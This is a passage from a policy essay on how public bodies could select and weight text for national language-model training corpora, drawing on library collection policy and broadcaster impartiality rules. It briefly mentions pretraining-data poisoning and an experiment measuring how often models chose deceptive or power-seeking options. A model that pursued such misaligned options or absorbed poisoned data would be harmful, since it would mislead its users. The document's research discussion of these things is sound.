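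### The lean that corpora have anyway

A corpus that no government has influenced also leans politically. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues found in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every training set they examined. Four pretraining sets had between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In two post-training sets, the ratios were 4.46 and 6.28 to one. On average, only 5.4 percent of documents in the pretraining sets leaned either way, and about half that share did in the post-training sets.

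The team also measured how strongly the training data and the finished models supported eight kinds of policy, including a larger welfare state and stricter migration rules. The two matched closely, with an average correlation of 0.88, and most models had these stances before any post-training. On law and order, both the data and most models had hardly any lean.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem that corpora determine political stances, because each is based on eight policies. The stances in the pretraining sets are also so similar (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model would probably match another model's corpus about as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues call the link associative, not causal.

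The builders of the corpora had filtered their text in very different ways, yet all the corpora leaned the same way politically, and only the strength of the lean varied on some issues. A body that filters only for quality should therefore expect roughly the politics of the web. Going without a selector doesn't keep out people with an agenda either. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that outsiders can get text into pretraining data by posting it in public discussion areas of websites.

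### Post-training is cheaper, but it doesn't erase everything

A government that controlled a developer could ignore the corpus and change the model's stances in post-training, which takes far less text and computing. Liu and colleagues varied the mix of answers to at most 200 survey questions and produced models that sided with Democrats over Republicans from 0 to 99 percent of the time. By contrast, a single pretraining run in the experiments on AI behaviour took about 20,000 hours on high-end chips.

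Post-training also shifts a model's values quickly. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on real ChatGPT conversations, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on a different set of instructions made it more supportive of immigration instead.

Changing a model's behaviour through a system instruction, the text a developer places before every conversation, takes even fewer resources. But crude uses tend to attract attention. After users noticed in 2025, xAI had to acknowledge that a change to its chatbot Grok had steered it towards one political topic.

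A comparison by Waight and colleagues gives some idea of what direct control of a developer can add. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave more pro-China answers than GPT-4o on 99 percent of their prompts, and did so in English as well as Chinese. DeepSeek's training data surely differs from OpenAI's, so not all of that gap comes from post-training or regulation.

The choice of pretraining texts matters much only if its effects last through post-training, and they did in the best test so far, the experiment on AI behaviour. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, with over two million example conversations, and then a system instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model whose corpus had the added good examples still picked the misaligned option only 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on the unaltered corpus.

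The effects of the bad examples were less durable. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout pretraining behaved better than the model trained on the unaltered corpus, perhaps because post-training can correct a tendency more easily when the model already represents it clearly. When the bad examples came late, some of the harm lasted.

This test is limited because the post-training was not really aimed at changing what the pretraining had taught. The safety examples in the post-training data were mostly about refusing dangerous or abusive requests, while the test was about deception and seeking power. The political data has a similar limitation, because the stances that Ceron and colleagues measured survived post-training on data that leaned the same way as the corpus, and even more strongly.

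When post-training does address the subject, it can remove a preference. Liu and colleagues took models that strongly preferred one party and fine-tuned them again on a balanced mix of answers to the same questions. The preference disappeared, however strong it had been. A balanced mix did not work when they used preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. To bring a strongly Republican model back to the middle with this method, they needed a clear majority of Democratic answers. All of these preferences came from earlier fine-tuning, so preferences acquired in pretraining may be harder or easier to remove.

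System instructions do not reliably override a slant learned in training. In one test by Liu and colleagues, an overriding instruction in the prompt flipped 58 percent of the answers of models that had been neutral throughout training, but only 2 percent for models that had leaned Republican throughout. Preferences can also spread between models. When a smaller model learned from a larger one's output, it took on the larger model's political preference even though the output contained no questions of opinion. A developer who uses a public model to produce training data could therefore pass on its slant without handling the public corpus.

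Post-training seems to remove the leanings it addresses and leave much of the rest. Developers can only address subjects they have thought of. A company in California will check its model's answers on abortion and immigration long before it checks them on the merger of two Norwegian counties, and it may have no employee who would recognise a slanted answer about the merger. The corpus is therefore most likely to determine a model's answers on domestic questions in small countries, which are also the questions where a public corpus could contribute most.

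The corpus can also influence models that a government doesn't control. If the Norwegian or Taiwanese government publishes a large, clean and free corpus in its own language, an American company may well use it, even though neither government can order the company to change its post-training.

### A small share of the corpus can be a large share of a subject

A public corpus of 1.2 billion tokens, a little smaller than Taiwan's, would make up 0.008 percent of the text in a pretraining run of 15 trillion tokens. In a national mix of 10 billion tokens for continued pretraining, it would make up 12 percent, or 1,500 times as much. These shares alone do not establish that the corpus is harmless in the large run or powerful in the small one.

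For any particular question, though, the share of the text on that subject is a better guide:

topic share = (w × c) / (w × c + o)

Here c is the number of tokens on the subject in the public corpus, o is the number in the rest of the training text, and w is the sampling weight of the public corpus compared with the rest. Suppose the subject is a disputed land reform, and the public corpus has 2 million tokens about it, nearly all from the ministry in charge. The large run has only 3 million others, from blogs and foreign reports, because the national newspapers block crawlers. The national mix includes those newspapers under a licence, and they wrote 18 million tokens about the reform. With equal weights, the figures are as follows:

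| | Large pretraining run | National mix |
|---|---|---|
| All training text | 15 trillion tokens | 10 billion tokens |
| Share of the public corpus | 0.008% | 12% |
| Tokens on the reform in the public corpus | 2 million | 2 million |
| Tokens on the reform from other sources | 3 million | 18 million |
| Public corpus's share of text on the reform | 40% | 10% |

The ministry's account makes up four times as large a share of the text on its topic in the large run, even though the public corpus is 1,500 times more diluted there. If the developer of that run also gave the public corpus a weight of four because it is clean and well written, the account's share would rise to 8 million of 11 million tokens, or 73 percent.

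The numbers in the example are invented, but the Chinese part of CulturaX follows the same pattern. State-coordinated text makes up 1.64 percent of it overall and up to 24 percent on some political subjects. The amount of text that changed Llama 2's answers was also small in absolute terms, at 3.3 million tokens or less, which would be under 0.3 percent of the public corpus in the example.

The formula ignores the order of the text and treats the 3 million other tokens as if they all contradicted the ministry's position. It also doesn't account for the general attitude to the government that a model can learn from text that never mentions the reform. The topic share is still a better first check than the size of a corpus, which is what governments usually announce.

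### When selection has a large effect

Waight and colleagues hypothesize that an institution's influence is strongest when it produces a lot of text of one kind, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and spoken mostly in the institution's own country. Their smaller study of official vaccine schedules suggests that this also holds for public health agencies, so the conditions that help propaganda may also help sound medical advice.

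Norwegian meets the condition on language almost perfectly, but the licensed newspapers have many owners and thousands of writers, so their wording is unlikely to be uniform unless the library selects only a few of the papers. The Dutch council documents are numerous but record arguments between parties. The *People's Daily* corpus is large and consistently worded, but a great many other people write in Chinese, and their text dilutes its influence.

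Taiwan is a harder case. Its agencies write in a fairly uniform official style, which would be a reason against including their corpus. But mainland text affects answers in traditional Chinese more than in any other script or language tested except simplified Chinese. Without a Taiwanese corpus, a model would depend more on text over which Beijing has some control, so it wouldn't be neutral about Taiwan. A modest public corpus could reduce that text's influence even if the ministry's selection was somewhat one-sided.

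The experiments point to further conditions that depend more on the developer than on the selecting body. The effect is larger when the public corpus comes late in training or has a high sampling weight. It is also larger when post-training doesn't cover the subject, or covers it only in another language, and when the model answers without searching the web.

A model's values would be most susceptible to the choice of texts if its developer took a foreign model trained on little text in the national language, continued its pretraining on a small mix in which official documents were nearly the only source on domestic policy, and then fine-tuned it on English instructions. This is close to what the researchers did with Llama 2, and it is one of the cheapest ways for a small country to get its own language model.

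## Writing the selection rule: what national libraries do

National libraries acquire some works through legal deposit, which requires publishers to hand over what they publish and leaves the library little to decide. Librarians choose other works, and in some countries deposited ones too, according to a written collection policy. A body writing a selection rule for a corpus can borrow from both methods, but neither covers filtering and weighting, which can change a corpus more than the rule for admitting texts does.

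### Deposit leaves little to judge

The German National Library takes almost everything published in Germany. Anyone there who publishes a book, newspaper, map or recording must send it two copies, free and without being asked, or one copy if the work is digital. The duty also covers clubs, companies and private individuals. Politik & Kultur's *Das Magazin der Republik* (2026), a collection of articles about the library, reports that it receives more than 13,000 works a day and holds over 57 million. In the same collection, Sven Lehmann, who chairs the German parliament's culture committee, argues that the library's democratic strength lies in not deciding what is relevant.

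The library's exceptions concern the form of a publication. It doesn't collect the paper edition of a daily newspaper if it receives an identical electronic one, and it expects printed copies of a print-on-demand book only if at least 25 copies are printed. Rules like these give officials hardly any chance to favour a party.

A rule about form can affect whose writing a library keeps. The legal deposit libraries of the UK and Ireland write in their *Joint Collecting Framework for Legal Deposit 2023-2030* that the system strives not to discriminate by content. They decline stationery without editorial content. They also can't yet collect some kinds of social media or databases that change constantly, and they warn that neglecting a format can mean neglecting the people who use it. Fan fiction sites, for instance, attract younger writers. A corpus builder who drops scanned leaflets because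 software misreads them would lose mostly the writing of small campaigns and clubs.

Taking everything also requires space. Holger Mann, a Social Democrat in the German parliament, writes in Politik & Kultur that the library's storage will be full by 2032, when it was due to get an extension. The federal culture commissioner has questioned the funding for the extension and proposed replacing second copies with digital ones. A government can therefore put pressure on a library that takes everything, but a shortage of shelves affects all publishers alike.

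### The web, where complete deposit breaks down

Deposit relies on publishers to send in their works, but website owners don't send in their sites. When the British Library began archiving sites in 2004, it had to ask each owner's permission. ITPro's *British Library warns web heritage at risk* reports that the library and its partners had saved 8,000 of an estimated eight million sites, or 0.1 percent. Since 2013, when regulations extended legal deposit to the web, the libraries have been able to copy sites without asking. The yearly snapshot now covers at least four million sites, according to the British Library's *Legal deposit and web archiving*. The Dutch team's opt-in crawls resemble the British system before 2013.

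The German National Library selects websites using what it calls "specific formal and content-related criteria" and usually copies each one every six months. Its web archive contains the sites of federal authorities and universities, some blogs, and sites about events such as elections. Lehmann's praise therefore applies more to the library's books than to its web archive.

The Library of Congress' *Web Archiving* guidelines give the clearest account of who approves a collection. Subject specialists called recommending officers propose it. A group drawn from several departments reviews routine proposals every quarter and divides resources among those it approves, while senior management decides on library-wide efforts. The recommending officers then choose the individual sites.

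The library aims to collect every site of the House and Senate, the federal courts and national election campaigns. It collects selectively from the executive branch and doesn't collect state government sites systematically. The election campaign category is a good model for a corpus because no librarian has to judge which candidates deserve a place. But the library generally can't copy paywalled pages, so a ministry's free website is easier to collect than a newspaper that charges.

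### Choosing under a written policy

American copyright law entitles the Library of Congress to two copies of every book published in the country, but it doesn't keep them all. Its policy starts from three principles adopted in 1940. The library should have what Congress needs, what records the life and achievement of the American people, and representative records of other societies. About 75 policy statements apply these principles to particular subjects, as Joseph Puccio, then the official in charge of collection development, explained to Wild (2024), in *How Does the World's Largest Library Decide What Becomes History?*

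Each statement gives its subject a level from zero to five. At level zero, the library collects nothing. At three, it collects enough to support university teaching, and at five, it collects every significant work it can. The Library of Congress's *Collecting Levels* describes these levels as aspirations that may change with budgets and staff.

The daily work is quicker than such a policy suggests. In *The Desire to Acquire*, Urschel (1997) describes watching two librarians who together judged about 600 deposited books a day. Even if they did nothing else for eight hours, they had about a minute and a half for each book. They usually rejected sales manuals, colouring books, most school textbooks and most self-published books. When one of them was unsure about a book, she said that uncertainty "usually means you should keep it."

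Two parts of a policy can also conflict. The library tries to include extremist and fringe works, which are often self-published, as Matos and Smith (2021) note in *Assessing the General Collections of the Library of Congress*. But the library takes very few self-published works, so it lacks most of them. In other cases the staff haven't followed the policy. Puccio told Wild that the library had received no children's books from Morocco for several decades, although it aims for level three in foreign children's literature.

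The library discovered the Moroccan gap because it had a written target to compare its shelves with. A corpus policy also needs targets that somebody can count. The Norwegian contract's demand for a "representative" collection has no such target.

Britain combines the two methods. Price (2020) reports in *The British Library Releases Content Strategy For 2020-2023* that legal deposit remains the foundation, and a separate content strategy covers what the British Library actively collects beyond it. The deposit libraries never dispose of deposited works. A curator with strong political opinions can therefore add books to the collection but can't keep out or throw away the books that publishers deposit.

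### Selection or censorship?

An author whose book a librarian turns down may well call the decision censorship. Lester Asheim's *Not Censorship But Selection* (1953) gave librarians their standard answer, which Pinnell-Stevens, in *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace*, still calls definitive. Asheim argued that a selector looks for reasons to keep a book, while a censor looks for reasons to reject it. The selector therefore judges the work as a whole, while the censor judges it by single words, so that "four letters have outweighed five hundred pages". The censor may also consider the author's nationality or politics, which the selector ignores. By Asheim's standard, a librarian who rejects a book for fear of complaints is also censoring it.

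Asheim conceded that librarians and censors apply the same vague standards, such as literary quality and the author's sincerity, and that people tend to find a book better written when they agree with it. The distinction between selection and censorship then rests on the librarian's attitude, which an outsider can't observe.

The two attitudes should lead to different decisions only about works with both merits and faults. A former minister's memoir, for example, might have the best account of a cabinet crisis and also a chapter of ethnic insults. A selector would find a reason to keep it or to exclude it, depending on which they were looking for.

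Psychologists have tested whether people behave this way, though not with librarians. *Choosing versus Rejecting* (Shafir, 1993) described a custody dispute between an average parent and one with strong advantages and strong drawbacks. Of the people asked who should get custody, 64 percent picked the second parent, and so did 55 percent of those asked who should be denied it. If the question had made no difference, the two figures would have added up to about 100. But *Accentuation and Compatibility* (Chandrashekar et al., 2021) repeated Shafir's eight problems with 1,026 people and found no consistent effect.

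A default is more dependable than telling selectors to think positively, because it settles doubtful cases whatever the selector's attitude. The rule could be that the body admits a work unless a named person gives a written reason that concerns the work as a whole.

Asheim's approach judges works one at a time, which leaves a gap when it is applied to a corpus. Ten thousand press releases from the same ministry might each deserve admission and together crowd out everyone else's account of a reform. To prevent that, a selecting body has to look at who published a text, which Asheim considered the censor's habit. The body can do so fairly if it uses the publisher's identity only to limit the total admitted from that publisher, never to reject an individual work.

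### What archivists proposed for training data

Jo and Gebru (2019), in *Lessons from Archives*, urged the builders of machine-learning datasets to learn from archives. Most builders took whatever was easy to download, whereas an archive starts with a statement of what it exists to collect. At the Hoover archives in California, for example, a committee sets this mission and a more detailed policy on what to seek and decline. Professional curators then appraise each collection for its rarity, authenticity and future value, and may discard single items when they process it. Archivists document these decisions as well as the contents.

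Jo and Gebru applied the idea to WebText, the corpus used to train OpenAI's early model GPT-2. WebText consisted of 8 million documents that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes. Its selectors were in effect Reddit's users, who in the United States were disproportionately young, male and urban. Jo and Gebru suggested complementing it with a second dataset of English from people who write little online, gathered through interviews and from archives that communities run themselves. They also wanted full-time data curators who could lose their professional membership for breaking a code of ethics, and consortia to share the costs.

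They admit that all this is expensive at the scale of a training corpus, and that active selection gives selectors power and invites political influence. They reply that dividing the selection among several layers of people spreads that power more widely than leaving it to a lone engineer. That helps against one biased curator, but much less against a government that appoints every layer.

Later proposals shared the decisions more widely. Jernite and colleagues designed a "data stewardship organization" in which people with a stake in the data decide together, and individuals and communities can contest the inclusion of their language data. They also warn that whoever writes the standards first tends to protect their own interests. *An Archival Perspective on Pretraining Data* (Desai and colleagues, 2024) treats existing corpora as informal archives whose builders make value judgements, intentionally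 or not.

Corpus builders mostly do describe what their corpora contain. Cargnelutti and colleagues released the Harvard books with details of each volume and both the original and processed text, so anyone can check what the processing changed. Consortia also exist, such as the one behind HathiTrust. Records of selection decisions are much rarer, and none of the public corpora compared above has a published list of what its selectors refused and why.

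### Quality filters select a second time

A library finishes selecting once it puts a book on the shelf. A corpus builder usually goes on to filter the admitted text for quality, often with a classifier, a small model trained to distinguish ordinary web pages from text that somebody has picked as good. Whoever picks the good examples therefore influences a second round of selection.

The filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, used Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as its examples of good text. Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt it for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. The filter favoured articles from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas. When they tried it on other kinds of text, its scores didn't match factual reliability or literary acclaim.

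Builders have since changed the examples their filters learn from. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used sample answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and kept the top tenth of pages. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) had a language model rate pages for educational value, then trained a classifier on the ratings. The classifier kept 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. Both filters produced models that did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, which is a good reason to use them, but those tests don't measure whose writing the filters removed.

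*AboutMe* (Lucy et al., 2024) compared ten quality and language filters on millions of websites whose creators describe themselves. It found that some of the quality filters in effect selected by topic, and that some language filters missed English pages from certain parts of the world.

These newer filters show another limit of Asheim's distinction, because a filter that selects pages for their merits can discard far more than one that only screens out faults. The toxicity filter for Apertus removed just 5 percent of documents, while a classifier for educational value discards more than nine-tenths of pages. The classifier would probably also score a ministry's patient explanation of a benefit cut above an angry post by someone who lost the benefit. A selecting body could check this by publishing the share of each tranche that passes the filter.

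### Changing the corpus without adding a text

The sampling weight can shift a corpus even further, because a tranche used four times counts as if it were four times as large.

Suppose a public corpus contains 50 billion tokens of newspapers, 40 billion of books and 10 billion of state documents. The table shows what happens when a developer trains on the state documents four times. In the last column, a quality filter has first removed 40 percent of the newspaper text, 20 percent of the books and 10 percent of the state documents. These numbers are invented.

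| Tranche | Share with equal weights | Share with state documents used four times | Share after filtering, with state documents used four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 50% | 38% | 31% |
| Books | 40% | 31% | 33% |
| State documents | 10% | 31% | 37% |

State documents make up a tenth of the training text in the first case, tie for the second-largest share in the second, and have the largest share with the filter. The list of admitted works is the same in the first two cases, so a critic who checked only that list would find nothing wrong.

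The developer may also have a fixed budget of 100 billion tokens. Using the state documents four times leaves only about 38 billion tokens for newspapers, so the developer never uses the other 12 billion tokens of newspapers. Under a fixed budget, giving one tranche more weight has the same effect as excluding part of the others.

A weight of four is realistic. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that up to four passes over the same text work almost as well as new text. A small country with little text therefore has a legitimate technical reason to repeat its cleanest text, which may well be government documents, so it is hard to tell from a weight alone whether the motive was political.

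### Three rules and how each fails

The simplest rule is to take everything lawful, as deposit libraries do. It gives a minister few decisions to influence, but it gives the most weight to whoever publishes the most. If the state in the example published twice as many documents, its share would rise from 10 to 18 percent, as if the developer had given its original documents a weight of two. The rule also excludes whatever the law bans, so in a country that bans criticism of the army, the corpus would contain none. Copyright narrows the corpus further, since a deposit library's right to receive a book doesn't by itself include a right to train models on it.

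The Library of Congress follows the second rule, selecting by written criteria. This lets selectors limit the ministry's press releases and look for the writing of people who publish little. But the criteria may leave so much room for judgement that a selector can justify almost any refusal. Staff may also fail to apply them, as with the Moroccan children's books, or apply them in a minute and a half. A government that wants influence would need to sway only the few people who interpret the criteria.

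Under the third rule, the selecting body admits every lawful text and publishes its weights and filters separately. The Library of Congress's collecting levels are a rough precedent, because they state publicly how strongly the library intends to collect each subject. Publishing the weights puts every preference on record as a number, and a developer who disagrees can apply other weights to the same texts. But developers don't have to follow the published weights, and those who change them might not disclose it. The selecting body could also give an unwelcome newspaper a weight of 0.01 and truthfully claim to have admitted it.

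The third rule is still the best starting point, because outsiders can detect its failures more easily. It needs two additions from the libraries: a written and signed reason for each exclusion, and approval of the weights by a person or group other than the selectors. Setting a minimum and a maximum weight would prevent the worst abuses. A maximum of two would limit the state documents in the example to 18 percent of the training text, instead of 31 percent.

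Libraries offer little help in choosing the weights within those limits, because they can hold works by a government's defenders and its critics without deciding how much of a reader's time either deserves. Broadcasters have limited airtime, so they have to decide every day how much to give each side.

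## Deciding what counts as balance: what public broadcasters do

British rules require broadcasters to give each view the weight that suits the subject. France's regulator looks for lasting imbalance among everyone who speaks on a channel, and German courts consider whether the public broadcasters' combined output is diverse. None of these rules sets a fixed share for each viewpoint, but a body that assigns sampling weights to texts sets such shares even if it never discusses them.

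### Britain: the weight a view is due

The British regulator, Ofcom, supervises the BBC as well as commercial channels. *Section five* of its broadcasting code defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another. The code requires only "due" impartiality, which means as much as is adequate or appropriate to the subject and the type of programme. A broadcaster therefore doesn't have to give every view equal time or cover every argument. In a letter to the Daily Telegraph, Ofcom denied that the rule is a "mathematical construct".

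The duty is stricter for bigger controversies. A broadcaster can balance its coverage of an ordinary political dispute over a series of linked programmes. For a major dispute, each programme or group of clearly linked programmes must include a wide range of significant views and give them due weight. The code also bars service providers from using their services to air their own opinions on political controversies.

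Broadcasters don't have to be neutral about everything. The *Broadcasting Act 1990* obliged the regulator of the time to make clear that due impartiality doesn't require "detachment from fundamental democratic principles", so a programme in favour of free elections doesn't need a guest who opposes them.

The 2025 edition of the BBC's own guidelines puts impartiality ahead of accuracy, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. The trade site IBC reports that the government has since considered giving accuracy equal importance in the BBC's next charter. A corpus also needs both, because two sets of false documents from opposing parties would be balanced but inaccurate.

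Ofcom monitors the BBC partly through audience surveys. Ofcom (2025) reported that, in May 2025, 70 percent of regular viewers of BBC television news rated it highly for accuracy and 68 percent for trust. These figures measure the BBC's reputation among people who choose to watch it, so they are weak evidence about its balance.

Each of the BBC's thematic reviews examines its programmes on one subject, such as immigration. A review takes months and usually draws on hundreds of interviews. Two former advisers to the BBC's editorial standards committee described these reviews to MPs in the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of the BBC* (2025). One review, on tax and spending, recommended that presenters ask anyone who wants more public spending whether taxes should rise to pay for it.

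One of the advisers, Michael Prescott, had asked whether anyone would check each programme against that recommendation. He was told not to worry because everyone at the BBC had read the report. None of the BBC staff he later spoke to had read it, and follow-up reports found that programmes hadn't fully carried out the recommendations. The staff he spoke to aren't a representative sample, but the check he proposed would have taken little work. It would take even less for a corpus, since software can count the sources in every tranche.

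### France: counting politicians, but not opinions

A 1986 French law requires television channels to present a range of opinion. The regulator, Arcom, believed it only had to check how much airtime politicians received. The press freedom group Reporters sans frontières complained that debates on CNews, a news channel, lacked diverse viewpoints, and Arcom declined to act.

On 13 February 2024, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled that Arcom, the broadcasting regulator, had to consider everyone on air when assessing a channel's pluralism, including presenters, commentators and guests. The court gave Arcom six months to reconsider, according to the court's summary, *Pluralism and independence*. Without this ruling, a channel could have divided politicians' airtime fairly and filled the rest of the day with commentators from one side.

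The ruling left open how a regulator should establish what a commentator thinks. Electron Libre's *Conseil d'Etat, a zany decision that violates the Media Freedom Act* attacked the ruling as an unjustified intrusion on editorial independence. Four organisations asked Arcom to go further and make nine television channels and five radio stations give each current of thought airtime in proportion to its weight in French society.

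Arcom refused, and the court upheld the refusal in July 2025. According to the Conseil d'État's *Pluralism in television and radio*, Arcom must look for a "clear and lasting imbalance" across a channel's programming, normally over a long period, and must not classify individual speakers by their opinions. Granting the request would have required a public authority to decide what people believe and how much airtime those beliefs deserve. Arcom still counts politicians' airtime, which is less intrusive because a politician's party is public knowledge.

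In its 2024 ruling, the court took no position on whether CNews was balanced, and in the later case it didn't assess the 14 channels named. Its test gives the regulator a good deal of discretion because it sets no numerical threshold for when an imbalance is clear or lasting.

### Germany: the whole output over years

German households pay €18.36 a month for public broadcasting. One woman refused to pay, arguing that the broadcasters helped the state exert power over public opinion. The Bavarian Administrative Court ruled that she had to pay because she could receive the programmes, whatever their quality.

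On 15 October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court disagreed, ruling that the fee can be unconstitutional if the broadcasters' overall output grossly fails to be diverse and balanced over a long period. Meese (2025), in *Broadcasting fee only considered unconstitutional in case of gross failure*, explains that the court considered diversity and balance to be targets that broadcasters can only approximate. The court sent the case back to Bavaria to examine the programmes and gave no indication that the broadcasters had failed.

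A later case, VG Ansbach's *Rundfunkbeitrag, Rechtmäßigkeit eines Festsetzungsbescheides* (2026), shows how hard this test is to meet. The Bavarian court held that another person who refused to pay had to show obvious and regular failings across all public television, radio and online output for at least two years, normally with an expert report that met scientific standards. A partisan programme isn't enough, and one broadcaster can make up for another's gaps.

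The claimant cited a University of Mainz study which found that public news was on average "not necessarily" more diverse and balanced than the private news it was compared with. The court dismissed this evidence because the study covered only nine news formats over three months, a limitation acknowledged in the study. A court in Regensburg dismissed another challenge to the fee in March 2026 (VG Regensburg, 2026).

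The Ansbach court also rejected public distrust as a measure of balance, whereas Ofcom surveys trust every year. The court considered the broadcasters' internal guidelines irrelevant because only the output counts. It did not think it unfair to ask the claimant for proof, since anyone can watch the programmes. That reasoning wouldn't work for a private corpus, such as Norway's licensed newspapers. A right to challenge a corpus for bias is of little use unless the challenger, or an expert acting for them, can read it.

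The German threshold is also too lenient for a selector to use as a target. Courts use it to decide when to intervene, not to set a broadcaster's goals. Because it applies to the output as a whole, a corpus could pass such a test even if nearly all its text on a disputed land reform came from the ministry in charge.

### When equal weight misleads

Giving two sides equal weight is misleading if nearly all the evidence supports one of them. Journalists call this false balance. The geneticist Steve Jones reviewed the BBC's science coverage for the BBC Trust, which oversaw the corporation at the time. He found much to praise but recommended changes. The Trust responded that programme makers must distinguish well-established fact from opinion and make the distinction clear to the audience.

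The BBC later applied this to climate change in staff guidance, which Carbon Brief's *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change* reproduces. The BBC accepts the position of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, as the best science, and its journalists don't need to include a "denier" to balance a debate. The BBC also warns them not to go beyond the evidence. A journalist can report that climate change makes a kind of event more frequent, but may not have the evidence to say that it caused a particular one.

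Sampling weights can make false balance far worse than it is in a studio debate. Suppose a corpus contains 9,900 documents that accept human-made climate change and 100 that deny it. A 50/50 split would mean training on each of the 100 documents 50 times and on only about half of the others once. The model would probably memorise parts of the 100 documents, and their errors would have as much weight in training as everything in the other 9,900.

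"Due" weight avoids this, but someone then has to decide what is settled. The BBC could rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) for climate change, but most contested policies have no such panel, and a government would be tempted to treat its own forecasts as established fact. A selecting body should therefore name the authority it relies on for each subject and choose one that doesn't answer to the government paying for the corpus. It should also treat only factual questions as settled. The IPCC can settle whether emissions warm the planet, but not whether to tax petrol, which also depends on what people think is fair.

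### The accusation of institutional bias

In November 2025 the BBC faced the opposite complaint, that it gave one side too much weight. Prescott had written a memo about its coverage of subjects including Donald Trump, transgender issues and the Israel–Hamas conflict. He sent it to the BBC's board and later to Ofcom and the culture ministry, and within days it was in the Daily Telegraph. Reuters reported that the director-general, Tim Davie, and the head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned soon afterwards.

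Most of the attention went to an episode of the documentary series *Panorama*, broadcast a week before the 2024 American election. The filmmakers had joined quotes from different parts of Trump's 6 January 2021 speech, so that he seemed to be urging violence directly. The BBC apologised for the edit but denied defaming him. Trump sued for $10 billion. In November 2026 a judge dismissed a claim about unfair business practices but let the defamation claim proceed, without ruling on its merits, according to the Associated Press's *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026).

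Prescott himself told MPs that he didn't think the BBC was institutionally biased. He praised its political reporting and called the faults "the odd problem here and the odd problem there", but thought they had systemic causes that managers hadn't examined. Caroline Daniel, the other former adviser, attended the same meetings and thought the BBC was willing to debate such problems and act on them. Turness also rejected the charge of institutional bias at an event covered in Semafor's *BBC News CEO who resigned over edit of Trump speech rejects charge* (2026).

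The memo is weak evidence of an overall slant. Brighton Journal's *BBC impartiality questioned* criticises it for not disclosing how Prescott chose his topics and for relying on studies that the public couldn't read. Prescott answers that the memo mostly quotes internal BBC reports, nearly all of which the full committee had commissioned. But a committee commissions reports on subjects it is already worried about. Anyone who searches thousands of hours of programmes for mistakes will find some, and a critic with the opposite politics could probably compile an equally long list.

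The dispute was also about what balance means. According to Prospect's *The BBC has bigger impartiality problems than its coverage of Trump*, Prescott thought the BBC should have made an "equally aggressive" programme about Trump's opponent, Kamala Harris. The magazine called this "a bizarre notion of editorial equivalence", since Trump's conduct had been unusual. Prescott had also complained that the BBC was biased against Israel, but the magazine pointed to critics who find it biased in Israel's favour.

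Prescott felt most strongly about a different story, in which BBC bulletins reported for 12 hours that insurers were charging people from ethnic minorities higher prices solely because of their ethnicity. A former BBC journalist investigated the story for the standards committee and found it untrue. Balancing viewpoints would not have caught the error, and repeating it in every bulletin resembles giving a false document a high sampling weight in a training corpus.

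Matt Brittin has succeeded Davie, and Katz (2026) reports who succeeded Turness in *Rachel Jupp Named BBC News and Current Affairs Director*. The BBC also planned to change how it investigates editorial concerns, according to Magzter's *BBC to overhaul standards panel as fallout from bias row continues*. MPs have since recommended ending political appointments to its board. None of these changes would show an outsider whether the coverage leans one way. Someone would have to check a sample of programmes chosen by a rule fixed in advance, and publish the results whatever they were. A body selecting documents for a training corpus can do the same with a random sample on each contested subject, before anyone accuses it of bias.

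### Ten thousand documents on one policy

Suppose a public corpus contains 10,000 documents about a contested housing law. The government wrote 7,000 of them, opposition parties wrote 2,000, and others, such as tenants' groups and landlords, wrote 1,000. The selecting body can reach any split it wants by giving each group this sampling weight:

weight = (target share × total documents) / documents in the group

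In the last election, the governing parties won 40 percent of the vote, the opposition 40 percent and smaller parties 20 percent. The body could use those figures as target shares, counting the smaller parties as the "others", or it could give the three groups equal shares.

| | Government | Opposition | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 7,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Share without weighting | 70% | 20% | 10% |
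| Weights for a 40/40/20 split | 0.57 | 2 | 2 |
| Weights for equal shares | 0.48 | 1.67 | 3.33 |

To match the split by votes, training would use 57 percent of the government's text and everyone else's text twice, which just fits within a maximum weight of two. Equal shares would exceed that limit, because each document by the "others" would count seven times as much as a government document.

Both targets are open to objection. If shares follow votes, a government that wins an election could ask for a larger share of the next corpus, even though its arguments about housing are no better than before. Voters also may not agree with their party about this law. Equal shares depend on how the body defines the groups. If it counts two opposition parties separately, there are four groups instead of three, and the opposition's share rises from a third to a half.

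The example also counts documents, while a model learns from tokens. If government documents average 1,500 tokens and all the others 500, the weights for 40/40/20 give the government 67 percent of the text, the opposition 22 percent and others 11 percent. The body should therefore use token counts in the formula.

Liu and colleagues found that models can exaggerate the majority view in their training text, so even the right token shares wouldn't guarantee balanced answers. Weighting also can't add arguments that are missing from the corpus. If tenants wrote nothing, for example, their share stays at zero whatever the weights.

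### Who sorts the documents?

Whoever assigns documents to groups can change the result without changing the targets. Say that 1,000 of the government's documents come from a housing institute that a ministry funds and directs, and an official moves them to "others". The counts become 6,000, 2,000 and 2,000, and the weights for a 40/40/20 split become 0.67, 2 and 1. The corpus still meets its targets on paper, but if the institute's documents are counted as the government's, the government has 50 percent of the text, and the tenants and landlords have 10 percent instead of 20.

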